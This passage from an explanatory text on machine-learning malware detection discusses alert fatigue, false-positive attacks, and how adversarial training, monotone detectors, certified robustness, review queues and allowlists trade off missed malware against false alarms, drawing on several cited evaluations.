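Alert fatigue is a broader problem than distrust. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it by quantities that a centre can measure, including the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious. Under this definition, fatigue begins when one of these quantities exceeds what the centre can tolerate, so the centre can detect it without asking analysts how they feel.

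A shortage of time can reduce *h* even if trust stays the same. Suppose a team can check 1,100 alarms a day. The invented detector normally raises 1,082, so the team can check them all. When an attacker alters 2,000 clean files, the total rises to about 2,010, and the team can check only 55% of them. If it chooses alarms at random and acts on every real one it checks, the share of malware stopped falls from 82% to 45%. A team that can rank alarms by score would stop more malware, as long as real malware still scores higher than the altered files.

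A more lasting response is to add an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising alarms on a specified harmless activity. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Its maintainers often add exclusions to rules that raise too many false alarms. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions on rules that were the collection's only protection against an attack technique lasted about as long as those on other rules.

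Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that adding an exclusion is quick and solves an immediate problem, while removing one requires finding out why it is there and whether anything still depends on it. A false-positive attack that lasted a week could therefore weaken detection for years. But the study covers hand-written rules that many organizations share, and it did not measure how many real attacks the exclusions hid. Exclusions on a company's own antivirus product may change differently over time.

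Organizations also switch off automatic blocking. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools. The tools still detect malware, but somebody has to act on the alarm to stop it.

### How often people heed malware warnings

Web browsers provide the largest body of field data on *h*. In May 2013, people who had agreed to share usage data clicked through 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malware websites and 23.2% of Chrome's. If people treated a file detector's warnings the same way, the invented detector would stop 76% of malware at Firefox's rate and 63% at Chrome's. A Microsoft employee had earlier put the click-through rate for Internet Explorer's warnings about malicious downloads below 5%.

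People heeded most of these warnings, so they had evidently not learned to ignore all security alarms. But the share of warnings that Chrome users ignored varied from 11.2% to 24.9% by week, probably in part because Chrome showed a full-page warning even when a trusted site had only loaded something, such as an advertisement, from a dangerous address. Users who knew the site may have assumed that it was safe and the warning was wrong.

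Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about encryption certificates in the same period. Careless website configuration often triggers these warnings, so users may have learned that they are usually harmless. This would fit the trust argument, but the two kinds of warning also differ in wording and the danger they describe.

Later evidence suggests that better warnings can increase *h*. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings, and noted that recent design improvements had made people more likely to heed them. Google (2024) reported that users bypassed fewer download warnings and heeded them faster after a redesign of Chrome, but published no rates. The new design separates "suspicious" files from "dangerous" ones, partly by the detector's confidence.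 This might limit the damage from false alarms if users who stop believing the milder warning still believe the stronger one.

None of these field studies followed the same people before and after a false alarm. They show how often people heed warnings and that a warning's design can change this, but they can't show how much a false alarm reduces *h* the next time.

### From ignored alarms to missed malware

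The fourth premise needs a case where earlier false alarms caused someone to ignore a real one. The 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target comes close. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system months before, and that it flagged the attackers' malware. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically.

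The detector correctly flagged this malware, but *h* was zero. It is less certain why the team didn't act. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but it could also have been too busy or have misjudged the alarm's importance. The case shows that ignoring a correct alarm can have serious consequences, but not that the team ignored it because of earlier false alarms.

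The evidence is strongest for individual steps in the sequence from false alarm to missed malware. Analysts recognize many false alarms, maintainers add exclusions that last for years, and experiments show that false alarms can delay or weaken responses. No study described here followed the whole sequence from an induced false alarm to malware that got through because of it.

### When the product blocks without asking

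If a product deletes or quarantines files automatically, the share of malware stopped equals the TPR and doesn't depend on *h*, unless users restore files or switch the product off. False positives in such products do direct harm by breaking computers and interrupting work.

On April 21, 2010, for example, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus product to mistake svchost.exe, a file that Windows uses to run many of its services, for malware. After the product removed the file, many Windows XP computers, including some at hospitals and universities, lost their network connections or kept restarting. McAfee withdrew the update the same day, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

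The mistake was in a signature, and there is no sign that anyone caused it on purpose. But a learned detector that blocked the same file automatically would do the same damage. The damage depends on how many computers are affected and how long they are out of use. In the earlier example of a company with a program on 8,000 computers, if a false alarm took six hours to correct, employees would lose up to 48,000 hours of access to the program. They would lose less work if they could do other work in the meantime.

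False alarms harm the makers of the flagged software even if every customer's computer keeps working. People who trust their antivirus product will cancel a download or remove the program, and some will suspect its maker of spreading malware. The harm grows as more people heed the warnings. If 1,000 potential customers see a false warning, the maker loses 500 if half of them heed it and 900 if 90% do. The makers of rare programs may also wait longer for a correction.

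Antivirus vendors have to find out whether a disputed file is malicious, correct the verdict and check whether the same error affects other files. In the printer case, just finding the cause took about six hours. This work takes time away from analysing real malware, so an attacker can harm a vendor by causing false alarms even when customers never see them and have no reason to lose trust.

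## What defences cost in missed malware and false alarms

An operator can make a detector harder to evade just by lowering its threshold. In the earlier evasion example, lowering the threshold cut the attack success rate from 43% to 21% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. A defence that raises every file's score has the same effect. A lower attack success rate is therefore a sign of a better detector only if the false-positive rate hasn't risen.

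At a fixed false-positive rate, many defences make the detector miss more unaltered malware. Let TPR₀ and *a*₀ be the detection rate on unaltered malware and the attack success rate without the defence, and TPR₁ and *a*₁ the same rates with it. If attackers alter a share *q* of all malware, the defended detector catches more malware when

TPR₁ × (1 − *q* × *a*₁) > TPR₀ × (1 − *q* × *a*₀).

A defence that lowers the TPR therefore pays off only if

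*q* > (TPR₀ − TPR₁) / (TPR₀ × *a*₀ − TPR₁ × *a*₁).

If the right-hand side is more than 1, the defence does harm even when attackers alter every malicious file.

### Adversarial training

The standard method of adversarial training, which trains a detector on correctly labelled altered malware, repeats two steps. A program first searches for the allowed changes that make the current model most wrong about each file, then adjusts the model to reduce those errors. In symbols, it looks for the model weights θ that minimize

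the average over training files of [the maximum over allowed *x*′ of loss(θ, *x*′, *y*)],

where *x*′ is an altered version of a file, *y* is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model is.

This defence counters evasion attacks by raising the scores of altered malware. Altered malware often looks partly like clean software, so a model that learns to give it high scores may also raise the scores of clean files. The operator then needs a higher threshold to keep the false-positive rate down, which makes the detector miss more unaltered malware.

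Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured how defences affect missed malware and false alarms in AdvDA, a Windows detector designed to cope with concept drift. AdvDA turns each program into an image and scores it with an image-recognition network. They retrained it each month on older files plus 500 recent ones, then tested it on the following month's malware, for five months of 2024. They set thresholds for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

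They used two attacks. The first was white-box and slightly changed every pixel of the image, without checking that any working program would produce the result. The second, MalGuise, altered real programs in ways meant to preserve their behaviour, and used only the detector's score. The table shows averages over the five months, and the attack success rates are also averaged over the three false-positive rates.

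| Adversarial training on | Success of pixel attack (larger changes) | Success of MalGuise | TPR on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Images with small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Images with larger changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered programs, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered programs, recent and older files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

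Training on small pixel changes cut the success rate of attacks of the same size from 100% to 3.2%, but gave little protection against larger changes. Training on larger changes did protect against them, but it lowered detection of ordinary malware by about 13 percentage points. By the formula above, this is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 20% of malware in this way. If they use MalGuise instead, the undefended detector catches more of the altered malware, about 61% compared with 52% for the defended one.

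Training on recent programs altered by MalGuise barely reduced detection of unaltered malware and lowered the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1%. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the success rate against the undefended detector varied between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. Altering the older training programs as well lowered the success rate to 3.2%, the lowest for MalGuise, but the detector then missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware. Its detection rate fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false-positive rate. Even if attackers altered every file, this detector would catch only about 30% of malware, half as much as the undefended one. Each monthly update also took over 18 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

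All these estimates assume that the success rates apply to everything each detector catches. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors in their study had caught. Such malware is probably easier than average to recognize, so the true losses may be larger. They also set the thresholds on clean files from the older data and didn't report false-positive rates on later files.

Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. The pixel attack makes small changes across the whole image, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places, so a model that learns to ignore one kind of change may not ignore the other. Li and colleagues suggest running a detector for each attack and flagging a file if either detector flags it, but they note that the effect on false positives would need testing. Two detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, could together flag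 up to 0.2% of clean files. To keep the total at 0.1%, each might have to run at 0.05%, where the invented detector catches 76% of malware instead of 82%. Unlike majority voting, this rule would also let an attacker cause a false alarm by fooling only one detector.

### Why adversarial training works for some models and not others

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) compares a linear model, a decision tree and a deep neural network on Android apps. With Drebin's features, training on the largest artificial changes reduced the linear model's F1 from 86.1% to 72.6%. The neural network's F1 stayed near 89%, but its training allowed only half as many changes.

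A linear model has one weight for each feature, so if training changes a weight to catch one altered file, it also changes the score of every other file with that feature. A neural network can treat a feature differently depending on what else is in the file, so it can adapt to altered malware with less effect on ordinary files.

The choice of training attack also mattered. A network trained on one realistic attack detected 63.6% of malware altered by that attack, but only 0.3% of malware altered by another. McFadden and colleagues found similarly narrow protection in the *REPLICANT* experiments. A network trained on artificial changes, made without regard to whether a working app could have the resulting features, did better overall, detecting 59.3% of malware altered by the first attack and 48.4% altered by the second.

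Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on artificial changes gave almost no protection against altered programs. The features may explain the difference. A Drebin feature is either present or absent, so artificial and realistic attacks can change the same features in the same way, whereas small changes to every pixel differ greatly from the effects of editing a program. Bostani and colleagues likewise conclude that, with features of the Drebin kind, protection depends mainly on whether training and the attack alter the same features.

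They also recommend subtracting the resistance that a detector already had. If it detects a share *R*₀ of altered malware before adversarial training and *R*₁ afterwards, the relative gain is

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀).

If training raises the share of attacks a detector stops from 60% to 70%, the relative gain is 25%, because a quarter of the attacks that used to succeed now fail. Reporting only the 70% would credit the training with resistance that the detector already had. But relative gain leaves out false positives, and Bostani and colleagues report performance on unaltered files as F1, which combines false positives and missed malware into one score.

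### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A monotone detector, whose score can't fall when a file gains features, blocks one kind of evasion completely. If *x*′ has all the features of a malicious file *x*, and perhaps others, then

*s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*).

If the detector flags *x*, then *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, so *s*(*x*′) ≥ *t* and it flags *x*′ too. This holds at every threshold, however many features attackers add and however well they know the model. Attacks that only add features therefore have a success rate of zero and can't raise the false-negative rate.

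For a linear detector such as Drebin, this means allowing no negative weights. The detector can't use signs of clean software as evidence, even when they are genuine. Suppose a messaging app and a trojan both request permission to send text messages. An ordinary detector might pass the messaging app because it has many other features typical of clean apps. A monotone detector can separate the two only if the trojan has a suspicious feature that the messaging app lacks.

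*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two early monotone detectors from 2018. One used decision trees for Windows programs and lost about 13% of its detection rate, which its developers considered the trade-off for security. The other allowed only non-negative weights in linear models and neural networks, and it stopped all evasion of the linear models and nearly all evasion of the neural network.

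Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the errors that defences add with a new design, MalSets. It turns each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value at each position across all the app's lists. Adding a feature can raise some of these maximums but can't lower any. A final layer with positive weights turns the maximums into a score. MalSets can also process features that appeared only after training, whereas the older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features.

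The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over 30 months. About one app in ten was malware. The white-box attack in the table could insert as many as 100 pieces of code from clean apps into each malicious one. The researchers calculated how each insertion would change the features instead of rebuilding every app.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
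|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network with Drebin's features | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% | 100% | 0% |
| New design, fixed list of features | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 97.1% | 0% |
| New design, all features (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets had the highest F1 of the monotone detectors, slightly higher than that of the ordinary neural network with Drebin's features. But its F1 was a fifth lower than that of the same design without the monotone restriction. Because this loss is measured in F1, it can't be compared with a fall in the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

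When attackers altered all the malware that the ordinary version of the new design had caught, its F1 fell from 48.1% to 2.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. The gap was much smaller when altered apps could be among the 400 that analysts labelled each month, because the ordinary version then learned from the attacks and had an F1 of 36.7%. If attackers kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was high enough that analysts were unlikely to check it, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3%. MalSets is therefore most useful where retraining is slow or attackers can avoid review, while the ordinary version is better where few attackers add features.

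### The same rule can protect malware detection and expose clean files

The guarantee covers only false negatives. Suppose a monotone detector flags a malicious file *m* and passes a clean file *c*. If someone makes a harmless version of *c* that also has all of *m*'s features, the detector must score it at least as high as *m* and flag it, because the features from *c* cannot lower the score. An ordinary detector can lower the score for such features, so it might still pass the file.

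No detector based only on a set of features can resist additions in both directions. Suppose again that it flags *m* and passes *c*, and consider a file with the features of both. The detector should flag the file if it is *m* with clean features added, but pass it if it is *c* with malicious features added. It can't do both, because the features are the same in each case. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, such as whether the suspicious code ever runs.

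Attackers often can't reach the clean files that people use. But large clean programs may be mistaken for malware even without an attack, because each extra feature can raise a monotone detector's score but never lower it. MalSets reduces this problem by keeping the largest values instead of adding up many small ones. A monotone version that added them up had an F1 of 36.3%, compared with 38.4% for MalSets.

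Herzog and colleagues also consider a clean app that has all the features of a malicious one. They report that this problem applies to 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all features. The wording is unclear, but these are probably the shares of malicious apps whose recorded features all occur together in some real clean app. If so, a monotone detector can't flag that malware without also flagging the clean app, and recording more features would reduce this conflict between missed malware and false alarms.

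The researchers did not test altered clean files. They warn that monotonicity does not protect against poisoning, and that someone could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to clean training files.

### What a proof covers

The proof for monotone detectors depends on the features as well as the model. Many detectors record what proportion of a file each byte value makes up. An attacker who only adds bytes to a file can still lower some of these proportions, and so lower a monotone model's score.

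Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define a guarantee in terms of the changes that an attacker can make. A detector is robust to a set of changes *M* if, for every program *P* and every version *P*′ that those changes can produce,

*s*(*P*) ≥ *t* implies *s*(*P*′) ≥ *t*.

A monotone model meets this condition if no change in *M* can lower any feature value. The researchers also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably processed features. Monotonicity therefore need not reduce accuracy if the features are right. But the proof gives little help in finding those features, since a robust detector's own score would qualify as one.

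ERDALT, their practical method, learns the processing from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for combinations of features, like this sum, that known changes never lower. It learns a linear function *L* with *L*(*d*) ≥ 0 for each known change *d* in the features, then applies a monotone neural network to the result. The effects of successive changes on *L* add up, so a series of known changes can't lower *L* or the score.

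Gimenez and colleagues ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. The last column shows the share that each detector still caught under all eight attacks.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
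| ERDALT | Combinations of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

With the standard EMBER features, the monotone network was less accurate than the ordinary one and easier to evade. With the 40 hand-picked features, it withstood every attack but had a much lower AUC. ERDALT was more accurate than the ordinary network and harder to evade. A random forest restricted to features that the known attacks never lowered did even better, but it isn't monotone and has no proof of robustness.

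Only the monotone network with hand-picked features has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a sample of attacks, and that guarantee assumes the attacker can't edit the malware's source code. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if developers know during training every way an attacker's changes can affect the features. It learned from 1,033 altered files, and a new kind of change could affect the features in ways those files didn't show. Even after a perfect result on 200 files, attacks of the same kinds could still succeed up to about 1.5% of the time, by the rule given earlier for tests without errors.

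Another kind of guarantee, called smoothing, covers any change to a file's bytes up to a certain size. In a simplified version, a detector divides a file into 100 parts, judges each part separately and flags the file if more than half of the parts look malicious. If 70 do, an attacker who can alter only 19 parts will leave at least 51, so the detector will still flag the file. The method can also protect clean files from false alarms. If 20 parts of a clean file look malicious, changing any 30 others won't make the detector flag it, because at most 50 parts will look malicious.

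Such a guarantee suits pictures better than programs, because a large change to a picture would be visible. Gimenez and colleagues point out that victims don't look at a program's bytes, so attackers can change as much as they like as long as the malware still works. They also cite a study in which smoothing considerably reduced a malware detector's accuracy.

Even if a verdict is guaranteed not to change, it may be wrong to begin with, so missed malware can stay missed. The certified TPR is a useful summary because it measures the share of malware that the detector flags and must keep flagging after any covered change. For a monotone detector with suitable features, it equals the ordinary TPR at every false-positive rate. Gimenez and colleagues report AUC instead, so their results don't show how much malware the detector would be guaranteed to keep flagging at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

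### A stronger attack against the same defences

Without a proof of robustness, the evidence for a defence is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked seven defended Android detectors and an undefended one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and tuned the attack to each defence.

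The strongest defence was PAD-SMA, which combines a malware detector with a second model that looks for signs of deliberate alteration, and uses adversarial training for both. In an earlier evaluation, 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes each succeeded at most 16.55% of the time, but the new attack succeeded much more often.

| Limit on changed features | Success against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|
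| Fewer than 10 | 36.34% |
| 50 | 89.79% |
| None | 94.56% |

Two other defences based on adversarial training held up fairly well against small changes, but with no limit on changes, the attack succeeded 96.62% and 99.45% of the time. Four defences that relied on a second model without adversarial training did worst. Fewer than 10 changes evaded them over 90% of the time, and 20 changes always did.

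Earlier tests had been too easy, partly because rounding weakened the attacks. The attacks calculated fractional changes, but an Android feature is either present or absent, so the researchers had to round the results to 0 or 1, which often made the attack fail. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only the rounding method in one established attack, its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% to 36.82%, so much of the protection seen with the original rounding had come from the weakness of the attack.

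The new results are close to a worst case, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed feature values without building working apps, and few real attackers know a commercial model in full. An attacker with less knowledge might succeed far less often. The new results still refute the earlier claim, which also concerned attacks on feature values. A better search method can't defeat the monotone guarantee, because no added feature can lower the score. An attack would have to remove or replace features.

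### Leaving the verdict open

When a detector with two thresholds sends doubtful files to a sandbox or a person, there is a third outcome, and TPR and FNR no longer add up to 1. For malware,

TPR + FNR + share deferred = 1,

and the same is true for clean files with FPR and TNR. An evaluation that simply leaves out deferred files can make both error rates look better than they are.

Suppose the invented detector blocks files that score at least 3.72, passes those below 2.33 and defers the rest.

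| | Blocked | Deferred | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious files | 61 | 34 | 5 |
| 999,900 clean files | about 100 | about 9,800 | about 990,000 |

If reviewers judged every deferred file correctly, the system would catch 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but at one minute per file, the review would take about 164 hours of work a day. Reviewers also make mistakes. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts judged 83% of alarms correctly. If reviewers here judged 83% of both malicious and benign files correctly, the system would catch about 89 malicious files and raise about 1,770 false alarms. A single threshold that caught as much malware would raise nearly 3,000 false alarms, so review would still help, but far less than if reviewers made no mistakes.

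Both kinds of attack can lengthen the queue. If attackers lower every malware score by one point, the number of malicious files blocked falls from 61 to 24, while deferrals rise from 34 to 51 and misses from 5 to 25. If they alter 2,000 clean files, as in the earlier example, they add about 1,000 files to the queue and cause about 470 outright false alarms. Reviewers who can't keep up must either let files through, which turns some deferrals into misses, or hold them, which stops people from using clean programs.

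Defences with a second model need the same choice. If the main detector would pass a file but the second model flags it as suspicious, the system Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe can either defer the file or conservatively call it malicious. In their experiments, they set the threshold for suspicion so that 5% of validation files exceeded it. If 5% of clean files did so on the network in the daily example, the second model would flag about 50,000 of them every day. Deferring them would overwhelm a review team, and calling them all malicious would raise the false-positive rate to about 5%. The researchers report that PAD-SMA performed slightly better than the next-best defence against large changes, but was less accurate on clean files and needed much more computation.

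### Lists of trusted software

A list of trusted software prevents false alarms on the files it contains, because the product passes any listed file whatever its score. These include false alarms caused by poisoned training data or, as in the 2013 printer case, by doctored copies of the file elsewhere.

Fewer false alarms also allow a lower threshold. Suppose a list covers 90% of the clean files in the daily example, and listed files are as likely as others to cause false alarms. At a threshold of 3.09, false alarms fall from about 1,000 a day to 100. The operator could instead lower the threshold to 2.33, keep about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch 95% of malware instead of 82%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because false alarms tend to involve rare programs that no one has listed.

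The risk depends on how the product recognizes a trusted file. The strictest method checks the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire file that changes if any part of the file does, against a list of trusted hashes. Malware can then get through only if someone lists it by mistake. But every new version of a program needs its own entry, and the list doesn't cover a clean file that an attacker has altered.

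Broader rules, such as trusting everything from one publisher or anything that closely resembles a known program, need less upkeep and cover new versions, but they also give malware a way to avoid the detector. If a share *u* of malware qualifies for trust, the detection rate falls to (1 − *u*) × TPR, even if the model would have scored that malware very highly. A learned detector can have a similar weakness if resemblance to trusted software lowers a file's score. In 2019, researchers reported getting malware past Cylance's learned antivirus product by exploiting its favourable treatment of certain trusted software.

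A list of exact hashes of known clean programs would complement a monotone detector. The detector can't use clean features as evidence that a file is safe, but the list can clear a known program without giving attackers anything useful to add to malware. It would restore some of the lost accuracy on common software, but not on programs that few people use.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Three figures are needed to judge a defence:

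- the TPR on unaltered malware at a stated false-positive rate, such as 0.1%;
- the TPR on altered malware at the same threshold, against an attacker who adapts to the defence;
- the false-positive rate on altered clean files at that threshold.

Evaluations should report each figure with and without the defence, at a threshold set on validation data, alongside the actual false-positive rate on unaltered clean files.

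| Study | Performance on unaltered files | Performance on altered malware | Altered clean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | TPR at three target FPRs | Attack success at the same thresholds | Not tested |
| Bostani and colleagues | F1 | Share still detected | Not tested |
| Herzog and colleagues | F1 | Attack success and F1 | Not tested |
| Gimenez and colleagues | AUC | Share that withstood all attacks | Not tested |
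| Jafari and Shameli-Sendi | FPR, FNR, accuracy and F1 | Attack success by number of changes | Not tested |

Only Li and colleagues come close to meeting the first two requirements, and none of the five studies meets the third. Salman and colleagues showed that such a test is possible when they altered clean files as well as malware.

At a threshold of 3.09, the invented detector from the earlier examples catches 82% of unaltered malware and 46% of malware altered to score one point lower. It also flags 46% of clean files altered to score three points higher. Now suppose a monotone detector catches 70% of unaltered malware at the same false-positive rate on unaltered clean files, and attackers can only add features. It would still catch 70% of malware after alteration, but it could flag close to 100% of altered clean files if attackers can add all the features of known malware to them. An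 evaluation that reported only the two detection rates would not reveal this weakness.
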